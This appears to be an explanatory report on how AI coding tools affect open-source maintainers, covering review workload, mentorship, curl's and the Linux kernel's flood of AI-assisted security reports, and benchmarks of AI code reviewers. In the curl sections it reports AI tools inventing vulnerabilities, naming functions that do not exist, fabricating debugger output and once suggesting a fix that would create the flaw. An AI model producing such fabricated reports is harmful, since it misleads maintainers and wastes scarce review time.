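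The extra review effort also depends on who used the tool. Some respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey said that AI-assisted pull requests from experienced developers are very well prepared and quick to discuss. About a quarter of those who described how their communication had changed said that it differed little, or even improved, when someone they trusted took responsibility for the code. Code from a maintainer's own colleague who uses an agent may therefore take less effort to review than before, while code from a stranger using the same agent takes more.

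### Do experienced developers end up doing the checking?

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues at Tilburg University tried to measure who does the extra work. They studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022. At the end of June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 projects written mainly in the supported languages with 1,095 written mainly in others, such as C and Java.

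The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. If pull requests rose by 10% in the supported languages and by 6% in the others, they would attribute the extra four percentage points to Copilot. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Rework trends in the two groups did not differ significantly during the year before the release, which supports the assumption. The researchers could not see who used Copilot. They chose Microsoft's projects because the company's employees were among the few people with early access.

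Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of new code and 4.3% more pull requests, relative to the comparison group. Rework, measured by the number of commits contributors added to a pull request after submitting it, rose by 2.4% with the number of pull requests held constant. The monthly estimates for the last six months were higher, between about 4% and 10%. The extra commits could mean that the first version was worse, or that reviewers had become more demanding.

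The researchers divided 1,699 people who had worked on more than three of the projects into quarters by how many commits they had made before the release. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits afterwards and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, called core developers in the study, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The abstract of *GenAI as a coding partner* (2025), a conference version of the study, attributes the drop in core developers' own coding to the additional reviewing.

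The numbers do not support that explanation well. The estimated 6.5% rise in reviews is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 14%. It also means only about ten more reviews a year for each core developer, while the researchers put the loss at 164 commits. Ten reviews at half an hour each would take five hours, so they would have to be much longer than that to account for the lost commits.

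Another explanation is regression to the mean. People selected for an unusually busy year tend to be less busy in the next one, and people selected for a quiet year tend to be busier. The researchers could have used the comparison languages to remove this effect, but their published equation has no separate term for busy contributors in those languages. Some of the 19% drop and the 43.5% rise may therefore have nothing to do with Copilot. The results for whole projects don't have this problem, because the researchers did not select projects by how busy they had been.

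In 2021, Copilot mostly completed lines and short functions, and the study's "least active" people were already familiar with several Microsoft projects. The study is good evidence that even this modest tool led to more code and somewhat more correction, but weak evidence that senior developers gave up their own work to do the correcting. It provides no evidence about what happens when strangers submit an agent's output.

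### Why a small increase can mean a much longer wait

Maintainers are not the only people who pay. Pull requests wait in a queue, and if reviews fall behind, everyone in the queue waits longer, including people who wrote their changes carefully by hand. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a project has ten hours a week for reviews, enough for 20 pull requests at half an hour each, and receives 18 a week. A pull request then spends an average of 1 / (20 − 18), or 0.5 weeks, waiting or under review. If arrivals rise by 6.7% to 19.2 a week, almost the same as the increase Afroz and colleagues estimated for 2025, the average becomes 1 / (20 − 19.2), or 1.25 weeks. The number of pull requests waiting or under review, which is arrivals multiplied by average time, grows from 9 to 24.

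The wait more than doubles because the project has lost most of its spare capacity. Pull requests arrive unevenly, and maintainers use their spare time to clear the backlog after a busy week. They used to have time for two extra reviews a week and now have time for 0.8, so each backlog lasts longer and often isn't cleared before the next busy week begins. In a project that could complete 40 reviews a week, the same increase in workload would raise the average wait only from 7.6 hours to 8.1.

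The formula comes from a model called M/M/1, which makes strong assumptions. It assumes that pull requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer at a time works through a single queue. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that every pull request stays in the queue until it gets a decision. Real maintainers work late in a busy week, skip difficult submissions or let them sit for a year. The formula also gives a long-run average, which a queue this full would take months to approach. The model shows why a project close to its limit is fragile, but it is not a reliable way to predict the wait at a particular project.

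It also counts every submission as a full review, and the Namur data suggest that this is wrong for obvious slop. If the extra 1.2 pull requests a week take two minutes each to close instead of thirty, they use the time of only 0.08 full reviews, and the average wait rises from 0.5 weeks to about 0.52. If they are plausible enough to need full reviews, and every review in the queue also takes 2% longer, capacity falls to about 19.6 reviews a week and the average wait rises to about 2.5 weeks. The added delay therefore depends heavily on how quickly maintainers can tell whether a submission needs a full review.

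In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 13.4% of respondents said they now review AI-written pull requests last. This keeps people who write code by hand from waiting behind those submissions, as long as the reviewer correctly guesses which ones are AI-written.

### When a mistake no longer shows what a newcomer misunderstood

Maintainers have often accepted slow reviews because contributors learned from them. Suppose a newcomer believes that a library numbers pages from zero, when it numbers them from one. If she writes her own code, it will contain that error, and the maintainer can explain it in a sentence. An AI agent that has read the library will number the pages correctly, but she may still hold the mistaken belief, and the maintainer can't tell from the pull request. If the agent makes a mistake of its own, the maintainer ends up explaining something she never misunderstood.

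In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source projects under a mentor. They searched the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to March 2026, and found 15 relevant threads, all from March 2025 or later. They then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen to cover the range of opinion on AI. Five were positive, four negative and six neutral. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme.

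Mentors said they could no longer judge applicants by their work. One received proposals that still contained the chatbot's line "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant with a sound proposal and later discovered that the applicant could not use Git, the basic tool for recording changes to code. When one mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, they sent back an AI-generated answer. One mentee said they would submit no more pull requests until their AI tool's usage limit reset.

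Mentors therefore spent more time checking and less time teaching. Some organisations began to interview applicants and watch them write code over a shared screen. One mentor estimated that a review took 20% to 30% longer when a contributor disclosed the use of AI, because disclosure led to an extra set of tests. This added scrutiny may be one reason why so few people in the Namur data disclosed anything. One organisation left the programme because it could not handle the additional work.

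Reviewers outside the programme describe a similar change. Of the 195 people who explained to Rahman and colleagues how AI had changed their communication, 54 said that they had become more direct and taught less. Several said that they match their effort in a review to the effort the contributor seems to have put into the code. The developers of Zig, a programming language, treat the review of a first pull request as an investment in a possible future colleague. They ban AI contributions partly because they believe such contributions destroy the return on that investment. For example, if a project spends two hours on each of 20 newcomers and one of them stays and contributes 100 hours of work, the project has spent 40 hours to gain 100. If AI brings in 60 newcomers and still only one stays, the project spends 120 hours for the same gain.

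Suspicion of AI use can also hurt newcomers who did the work themselves. At the EuroPython session that Wasser describes, a maintainer told a contributor that some work looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that they had written it the night before. A beginner who is told this about their first pull request may not send another.

AI also helps with some of the teaching. One mentor in Xing and colleagues' study used it to prepare introductory material and to answer newcomers' questions faster, and another thought that mentees who used it asked better questions. Several mentors checked contributors' understanding by asking them to explain why a change was right and how they had tested it, which worked whether or not AI wrote the code. A good answer shows understanding that mentors can no longer infer from the code alone, and a contributor who can't give one has to go back and learn.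 The check works best in a live conversation, where the contributor has less chance to ask a chatbot first, but that also takes the mentor's time.

Xing and colleagues did not interview any mentees, so we have only the mentors' guesses about what newcomers learned. Some experimental evidence supports the worry. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study in which developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance did worse afterwards on tests of comprehension and debugging, two of the skills a reviewer needs most. But the experiment measured learning over a short period, and a newcomer who stays with a project for years has many more chances to catch up.

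## How has AI changed the security reports that maintainers must handle?

Security reports are much harder for maintainers to put off than doubtful pull requests. A doubtful pull request can sit unread for a month, and usually the worst result is an annoyed contributor. But if a reported security flaw is real, an attacker may find it too, and everyone who runs the software is at risk until the maintainers fix it.

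The fullest public record of how AI has changed security reports comes from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Its library, libcurl, lets other programs do the same. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. He estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. He writes about the project's security work on his blog and in a weekly email called *Daniel's week*.

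### From private report to public notice

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled a security report in September 2025. The reporter filed it on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where only the reporter and curl's seven-person security team could read it. This secrecy gave the team time to fix the flaw before attackers learned of it. A team member usually replied within an hour.

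The team then had to check whether the claim was true. They asked questions and, if the reporter had supplied a reproducer (code meant to trigger the flaw), they ran it. This took between a few hours and several days and usually involved more than one person. Most reports ended at this stage because the problem was imaginary or an ordinary bug with no effect on security.

If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity. curl's vulnerability disclosure policy has four severity levels, from low to critical, based on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can do. A flaw that appears only with a rare combination of options is usually rated low. The team merged fixes for low and medium flaws in public without mentioning security. They held back fixes for more severe flaws until about 48 hours before a release, so that attackers would not have weeks to study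 the change.

The team also wrote an advisory listing the affected versions and the commit that introduced the flaw, and gave the flaw a CVE number, its identifier in an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the release, they privately warned the people who package curl for Linux and similar systems. They published everything on release day.

A false report takes up time at the slowest stage of this process and produces nothing. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one that AI had invented. It described a crash that never happened, attributed it to a function that did not exist, and included made-up output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program.

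A maintainer can quickly find that a function named in a report doesn't exist, but dismissing a report about real code takes much longer. For example, a reporter might correctly point out that the line that copies a username never checks its length, and conclude that a long name will overflow the space reserved for it. To reject the report, the maintainer has to find every place in the program that calls this code and confirm that each one already refuses long names, because overlooking one that accepts them would mean dismissing a real flaw.

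Stenberg's slides also quote an estimate from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast sells security software, but even at three minutes each, sorting would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

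### How curl's false reports came and went

The curl bug bounty, which began in April 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of submissions that were real vulnerabilities had been above 15% for years but fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed obvious AI slop and weaker reports from people whom AI had probably misled. He also thought researchers might have already found the easy vulnerabilities.

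curl was not typical. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, counted about one AI-invented report a week in 2025. That was "not bad", he said in *Quote of the week* (2025), published by the Linux news site LWN.

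Stenberg's team ended curl's bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit made-up flaws. According to Zorz, Stenberg said in April that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all produced with AI's help. The table shows how the flow of reports changed.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
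| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week by September | Less than 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Mid-to-late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Not published |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one batch from an AI scanner | 11% |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | None |

Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were submitting nonsense for money. Reports dropped substantially in February, although the team also moved from HackerOne to GitHub that month, which may have put some reporters off. Good reports then multiplied, which the end of the bounty can't explain. Better AI tools are a more likely reason. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same rise. He called the poll unscientific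 in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and people who had seen no change had less reason to answer.

Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs and 15–16% described actual vulnerabilities, so nearly six in ten described something worth fixing. The other four in ten did not, though they may have been duplicates or descriptions of behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

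### Why better reports made more work

At 3.5 reports a week and a 5% confirmation rate, curl's team would have confirmed about one vulnerability every six weeks in 2025. At twice that volume and a 15.5% confirmation rate, they would confirm about one a week. Each confirmed vulnerability needs a fix, an advisory and a CVE number, and some users also need the fix in older versions.

Hypothetically, if a report that turns out not to be a vulnerability takes three hours and a real one takes twelve, 100 reports with 5 real vulnerabilities take 345 hours, and 200 reports with 31 take 879 hours. Twice as many reports then take about two and a half times as long, not counting time spent fixing ordinary bugs.

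AI saves some of the time spent handling security reports, because they now often include a working reproducer. Writing one used to be difficult and now takes "a prompt or two", Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026). But he also complains that the reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. He estimates in his slides that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer, while the fix itself is usually quick.

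By May 2026, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers felt relief within days and reviewed features that had been waiting. No emergency followed, though he says he doesn't yet know whether attackers benefited.

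On 15 September, Luna Tong at the AI company Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw in almost three years, found with the company's new OSS Scanner service. After a certain kind of failed upload, curl kept using memory it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, under very unlikely conditions, run its own code on the user's computer. The team brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and published 24 CVEs with it. Stenberg also repaired three older versions, which took 55 patches, according to his weekly email of 16 October.

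Within days, about ten new reports arrived every day. Stenberg's next weekly email describes most of a week spent sorting them. From 26 October, the curl team asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws on GitHub, where anyone can see them and help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, but he hopes more people will share the work. The team had considered dismissing low-severity flaws, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so someone else could assign a CVE number to a real flaw even if curl refused.

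curl then joined the OSS Scanner programme, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. The suggested repair for that one would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings were useful in the sense that they led to a correction. However, many described problems that no user had ever met, and Stenberg said that he might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

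The public process has attracted help. By 21 November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and volunteers were submitting fixes for reported bugs. Many of these volunteers use AI tools. Stenberg welcomes them, but in that week's email he says he now spends more time reviewing their work.

On 5 December, curl had 19 CVEs waiting for its next release. The team had also set aside 25 findings from Anthropic until after that release. The 19 CVEs, plus the 45 published by mid-September and the 24 in October, bring the year's total to about 88. In April, Stenberg had expected closer to 50. Nearly all of the CVEs are low or medium severity, and fixing them makes curl safer. Many of the flaws had been there for years before anyone found them, so the increase doesn't mean that curl's code got worse.

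### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's maintainers also had to handle duplicate reports, because many people were running the same AI tools on the same code and finding the same flaws. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. He complained that people on the list spent all their time forwarding reports or telling senders that someone had already dealt with the problem.

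Private reporting makes the problem of duplicate reports worse because researchers can't see what others have already sent. If ten researchers privately report the same flaw, the security team has to answer all ten. On a public list, the second researcher can find the first report and avoid sending another.

Keeping AI-discovered flaws secret protects users less than it used to. New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, explains that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. An attacker with the same tool could find it that day too. The documentation therefore tells people to report AI-found bugs in public. This reasoning is convincing for flaws that popular tools find easily, but weaker for a flaw that took one researcher weeks to find with an unusual tool, because a public report might alert attackers to it.

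In November, Torvalds merged a larger, 14-patch revision of the security guide. According to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4 : le noyau durcit ses règles de sécurité*, the revision adds screening for first-time reporters and lets maintainers drop a report if its sender doesn't reply within seven days. It also confirms that bugs found by AI get no embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a fix, according to Rudra's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (2026).

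curl's team decides what to keep secret by how dangerous a flaw is, while the kernel's rule depends on how someone found it. The kernel's rule would not work well for curl, where every one of the hundreds of reports in the months before October involved AI. It would have made the high-severity flaw public a month before the fix.

Linux kernel maintainers are also fixing far more flaws. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVE numbers each. The figure passed 1,000 with release 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, according to a chart by Kroah-Hartman that the Russian site Linux.org.ru described in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Kernel developers deliberately assign CVE numbers even when in doubt, so many of these flaws may be minor. But the tripling is too large and sudden to be normal growth, and Kroah-Hartman hinted that tools had recently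 become better at finding bugs.

### Can fixing keep up with finding?

The ACM paper cites Google's CodeMender as an example of AI helping with security. Its 72 fixes come to about a dozen a month across all the projects it worked on. Other AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl alone over eight to ten months, but most of those repaired ordinary bugs, and only a dozen or so of the flaws were confirmed vulnerabilities. CodeMender's fixes also arrived as finished code, so maintainers have to review them but don't have to write them.

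Large companies are fixing more flaws too. According to Stenberg's slides, in spring 2026 Google fixed 127 security flaws in its Chrome browser, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52 in its products, up from 20. These companies can pay people to do the work. Stenberg points out that the number of open-source maintainers is not growing as fast, and he expects their backlogs to grow.

Thirteen days after curl received the November batch, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. But several of curl's developers work on it full time, and Stenberg says they "worked fiercely" to get through the assessments. A volunteer who maintains a library alone in the evenings could need months for the same batch.

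### One flaw, three releases

A fix in curl protects users only once it is installed, and many of them depend on someone else to install it. In *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32* (2026), Stenberg describes a meeting with IT staff at a very large American power infrastructure company. Their security scanner had found an old copy of libcurl with several known vulnerabilities on a Windows computer, and they asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another company's program had installed the file and only whoever built it knew which options they had used. A replacement built with different options could crash the program.

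Three groups therefore have to act, one after another:

1. curl's maintainers write the fix and release a new libcurl.
2. The company that makes the Windows program builds its own copy of the new libcurl, tests the program with it and releases an update.
3. The power company tests the update and installs it on its computers.

The high-severity flaw took 29 days to get from the first report to curl's release. If the program's maker then needed 30 days and the power company another 45, the power company's computers would stay vulnerable for 104 days. For the last 75 days, attackers could read exactly what was wrong in curl's advisory. If curl's team had fixed the flaw in one day, the total would still be 76 days.

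Stenberg says that thousands of Windows applications use libcurl. Each maker that ships its own copy has to repeat the second step, so a power company that runs five such programs has to wait for five updates. Some makers build libcurl directly into their program, which leaves no separate file for a scanner to find, so the customer may not know that the program needs an update.

Some systems don't need the full sequence of releases described in the ACM paper. On most Linux systems, many programs share one copy of libcurl, so a single update from the system's publisher repairs them all. This is why curl's team warns those publishers in advance.

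The chain also creates work for the maintainers at its start. Some customers can't move to the newest version of curl because they would have to test whether it behaves differently. Stenberg maintains three older versions for them and copies the security fixes into each. The December release required 43 such patches.

### Does it help to restrict the strongest models?

In April 2026, Anthropic initially withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. It gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix the most pressing problems before everyone else had the model. The ACM paper expresses doubt about the value of this kind of restriction.

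curl's first experience supports them. In May, a scan with Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team accepted one, of low severity, as Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Three of the others were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more real vulnerabilities in the same code. An attacker without access to Mythos would have missed very little in curl. But those tools had already led to hundreds of repairs, so Mythos had less left to find there than it would in most projects.

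Restricting access can also keep out the people it is meant to help. Anthropic offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg signed the contract. He waited weeks without getting access, and someone else who had it eventually ran the scan for him.

The high-severity flaw is better evidence for restricting access. Researchers had been sending curl AI-assisted reports daily for months, but none had reported this flaw before Anthropic did. Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses, so the discovery may be due to Tong's skill or the software around the model. Either way, Anthropic told the maintainers privately, and they released a fix 29 days later. If every attacker had received the same scanner on 15 September, some could have spent those 29 days building an attack.

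The duplicate bug reports sent to the kernel also support delaying the public release of bug-finding tools. If several people find the same bug on the same day because they share a tool, maintainers lose most of their head start once that tool becomes public. Restricting access preserves that head start until publicly available models can find the same bugs.

How much a few months' delay helps depends on how quickly maintainers can use the time. Three months would have covered the fix for curl's high-severity flaw and part of the chain of updates that followed. For a library with a single volunteer maintainer, the delay would help only if that person had time to make the repairs.

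## Can AI tools take over part of the review?

Many maintainers now use AI tools to check code that other people generated with AI. Michael Neale, an engineer at the American technology company Block, described this to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, as "fighting fire with fire". If AI can do enough of the checking, more submissions need not mean more hours of review, and the ACM paper's main warning is much weaker.

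### What an AI reviewer does with a pull request

On 26 February 2025, GitHub released a preview of Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that maintainers can ask to review a pull request. It reads the change and some of the code around it, then posts a summary and comments on particular lines, some with suggested replacements. This usually takes minutes at most, so the contributor can correct mistakes before a maintainer looks at the code. A maintainer still decides whether to merge the change.

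Some AI reviewers are agents that also explore the rest of the project. To review the earlier fix to the page-counting library, an agent might search for the code that calls the function, read the tests and work out what happens with an empty list. It could also run the new line, but agents rarely do. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that the best reviewer they tested ran code in only 9.7% of its steps, and that agents spent most of their steps reading and searching.

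An agent could well catch the empty-list mistake, because the diff contains all the arithmetic. It has much less information for judging whether the library should offer an `exact` option, since the code doesn't show what users want or how much upkeep the maintainers will accept. AI comments are correspondingly narrow. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026), a study of review conversations, found that more than 95% of AI comments were about improving the code or finding defects. Human reviewers also tried to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

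### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later. The researchers gave each AI reviewer the project as it stood at the time, without mentioning that there was a bug, and asked for a ranked list of problems. An AI reviewer got credit if one of its first five findings matched the known bug.

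The table shows four of the ten models they tested on 1,000 pull requests.

| Model | Share caught of bugs that human reviewers had caught | Share caught of bugs that human reviewers had missed | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
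| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 | $0.13 |

Across both groups of bugs, the best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. For a maintainer who already reviews carefully, the bugs that people missed matter most, and Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of them. Together, people and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of the bugs. That total depends on the mix of bugs, which the researchers collected in roughly equal numbers of each kind, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

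The scores may also overstate performance on new pull requests. On 800 pull requests from two private company repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explained only a fifth of the gap in performance. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the open-source fixes during training, which could not have happened with the private code.

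AI reviewers' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff. The reviewers did worse on pull requests that fixed bugs and on long changes, but long changes are where maintainers need the most help. Lucy Liu, a maintainer in Sydney, told Information Age that contributions of several thousand lines are much harder to review.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, a second test by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), the best systems found a far smaller share, only about a third of the known bugs in 174 pull requests to Python projects. This lower figure seems to come mostly from the use of older models. The newest OpenAI model tested as a reviewer was GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 mini scored almost the same in both studies. It found 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*, all of which had got into the official code, and 33.4% of the equivalent bugs in Yang and colleagues' test.

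### False alarms and distrust

Opus 5 wrote about 1,200 words per pull request and reported about six findings, most of which were about something other than the known bug. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many were false alarms. Some were probably real problems, but a maintainer would have to read them all to find out.

Pereira and colleagues used AI judges to measure how many review comments were useful. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A comment counted as useful if it made any valid suggestion, including one about style, so a tool could score well while missing the most important problem.

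Developers don't adopt most of what AI reviewers suggest. In Zhong and colleagues' data, projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of developers' responses to AI comments, cites earlier research in which about 60–70% of such comments stayed unresolved. A comment can be correct and still go unresolved, because the developer may fix the problem another way or think it too minor to fix.

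Linux kernel developers have publicly disagreed about whether AI tools can take over part of the review. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that a team at Google built to help them catch bugs. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), the kernel developer Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko mandatory for memory management changes, citing a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment, and he and others thought the tool added work for already overloaded people.

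The hit rate per review can be much higher than the hit rate per comment. Suppose Sashiko reviews ten changes and makes three comments on each. If six of the reviews each identify one real bug, the hit rate per review is 60%, but only six of the 30 comments, or 20%, are about a real bug. Sashiko's developers estimate from limited manual checks that fewer than 20% of its findings are false, and they describe most of those as a grey area. Both sides could be right if the developers count any correct remark and Morton counts only actual bugs.

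Many kernel developers seem willing to accept the false alarms. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on LWN, pbonzini (2026) reported that most of the developers he had exchanged views with found them acceptable. He added that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but "we just call them questions instead". He also said that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in his own recent work, including a few small bugs. Torvalds defended AI in July. Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, quotes him as saying that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects".

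Even an accurate AI reviewer may not save time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and finished no sooner. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many of the AI's comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. Both studies may have used weaker models than those available now. But even with a better model, a maintainer who still reads every line has to read the AI's comments too. To save time, the AI has to let the maintainer skip part of the review or get the contributor to fix mistakes before the maintainer starts.

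### What happened when maintainers adopted Copilot Reviewer

Three of the Tilburg researchers who had studied Copilot as a coding tool also measured its effect as a reviewer. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) treated the reviewer's launch as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that affects some people and not others. They followed 2,591 maintainers across 3,937 Python projects, each with at least 100 stars, from March 2024 to February 2026.

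Of these maintainers, 689 reviewed at least one pull request with Copilot Reviewer's help, and the other 1,902 never did. The researchers again used difference-in-differences, comparing adopters with maintainers who had not adopted the tool.

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed per maintainer | +10% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests from people | +8% |
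| Pull requests from bots | +5% |
| Lines added per pull request from people | −14% |
| Files changed per pull request from people | −34% |
| Lines added per pull request from bots | +4% |

These increases are small for most maintainers. The typical maintainer in the sample reviewed about 1.4 pull requests a month, and a 10% rise on the researchers' scale would add roughly one every four months. For someone who reviewed 20 a month, it would add about two a month.

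The averages also don't show how the numbers changed over time. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, soon returned to their old level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while those from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were simple rule-based programs, such as those that propose dependency updates. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, so the study provides little evidence of how well Copilot Reviewer handles agents' pull requests.

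Xu and colleagues also found that, at any given moment, maintainers were 4.2% more likely to merge an open pull request from a person if Copilot had reviewed it. If the chance of merging stays constant over time, that would shorten an average wait of 24 hours to about 23. For bot pull requests that Copilot had reviewed, the chance was 21.5% lower, which would lengthen the same wait to almost 31 hours. Copilot's advantage shrank as changes grew longer.

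The result for bots is weak evidence that Copilot slows merging. The researchers compared bots' pull requests that Copilot had reviewed with all pull requests it had not reviewed, including ones from people, so the gap may only mean that bots' pull requests wait longer in general. Maintainers may also ask Copilot to review the updates they already doubt. Time to merge includes the time a pull request sits untouched, so neither result shows how much work the maintainer did.

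The researchers conclude that the tool adds to the maintenance burden, but their results support this only in part. Although maintainers had no control over the launch date, they chose whether to use the tool, and they may have turned to it because they were getting busy. The definition of an adopter could also produce the early jump by itself, because a maintainer who reviews 30 pull requests in a month is more likely to come across Copilot in one of them than a maintainer who reviews two. Xu and colleagues left out each adopter's first Copilot-reviewed pull request to reduce this bias, but they still counted the rest of that busy month.

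They also counted the pull requests that maintainers reviewed, not the number that arrived. The count would therefore also rise if maintainers used time saved by Copilot to clear a backlog. The pull requests were shorter, too, and 8% more of them with 14% fewer lines each would leave about 7% fewer lines to read in total.

A second analysis, based on how much each maintainer used the tool, also showed an early jump and a later decline. But its table marks the estimate for pull requests from people (0.216) as highly significant, even though it is smaller than its standard error (0.234), so at least one of those entries must be wrong.

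### How a faster step can add work

Faster reviews can still leave maintainers with more work if submissions grow enough. A 25% increase in submissions cancels a 20% cut in the time per review, and a 67% increase cancels a 40% cut.

Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors submit more when they can count on instant feedback. Splitting work into smaller pull requests can also add to maintainers' work, because someone has to open each one, recall the background, wait for the tests and record the change, regardless of its length. Suppose this takes ten minutes, and reading a 300-line change takes another 30. One large pull request then takes 40 minutes. If the contributor sends three pull requests of 100 lines instead, and AI cuts the reading time by 20%, they take 30 minutes of overhead and 24 of reading, or 54 minutes in total. The smaller changes may still be worth the extra time, since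 mistakes are easier to spot in them.

Maintainers can also fill the time they save with new work. Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open-source programs, told Information Age that AI tools can let maintainers create a lot more work for themselves, because they start on ideas they never had time for. This work is much more pleasant than dealing with a stranger's broken pull request, but each new feature needs upkeep, which can add to their workload later.

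### What maintainers say they save

Zorz reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's 2026 survey said they use AI tools to help vet submissions. They mostly use the tools to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Respondents who use AI estimated that it cuts their review time by more than 40%, though about one in five developers said it slows them down on the most complex tasks.

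These are self-reports, and nobody timed the work. But if the 40% figure is even roughly right, it is strong evidence against the ACM paper's warning. If a project had the 7% rise in pull requests that Afroz and colleagues estimated, and saved 40% of the time on every review, it would spend about 36% less time reviewing than without AI.

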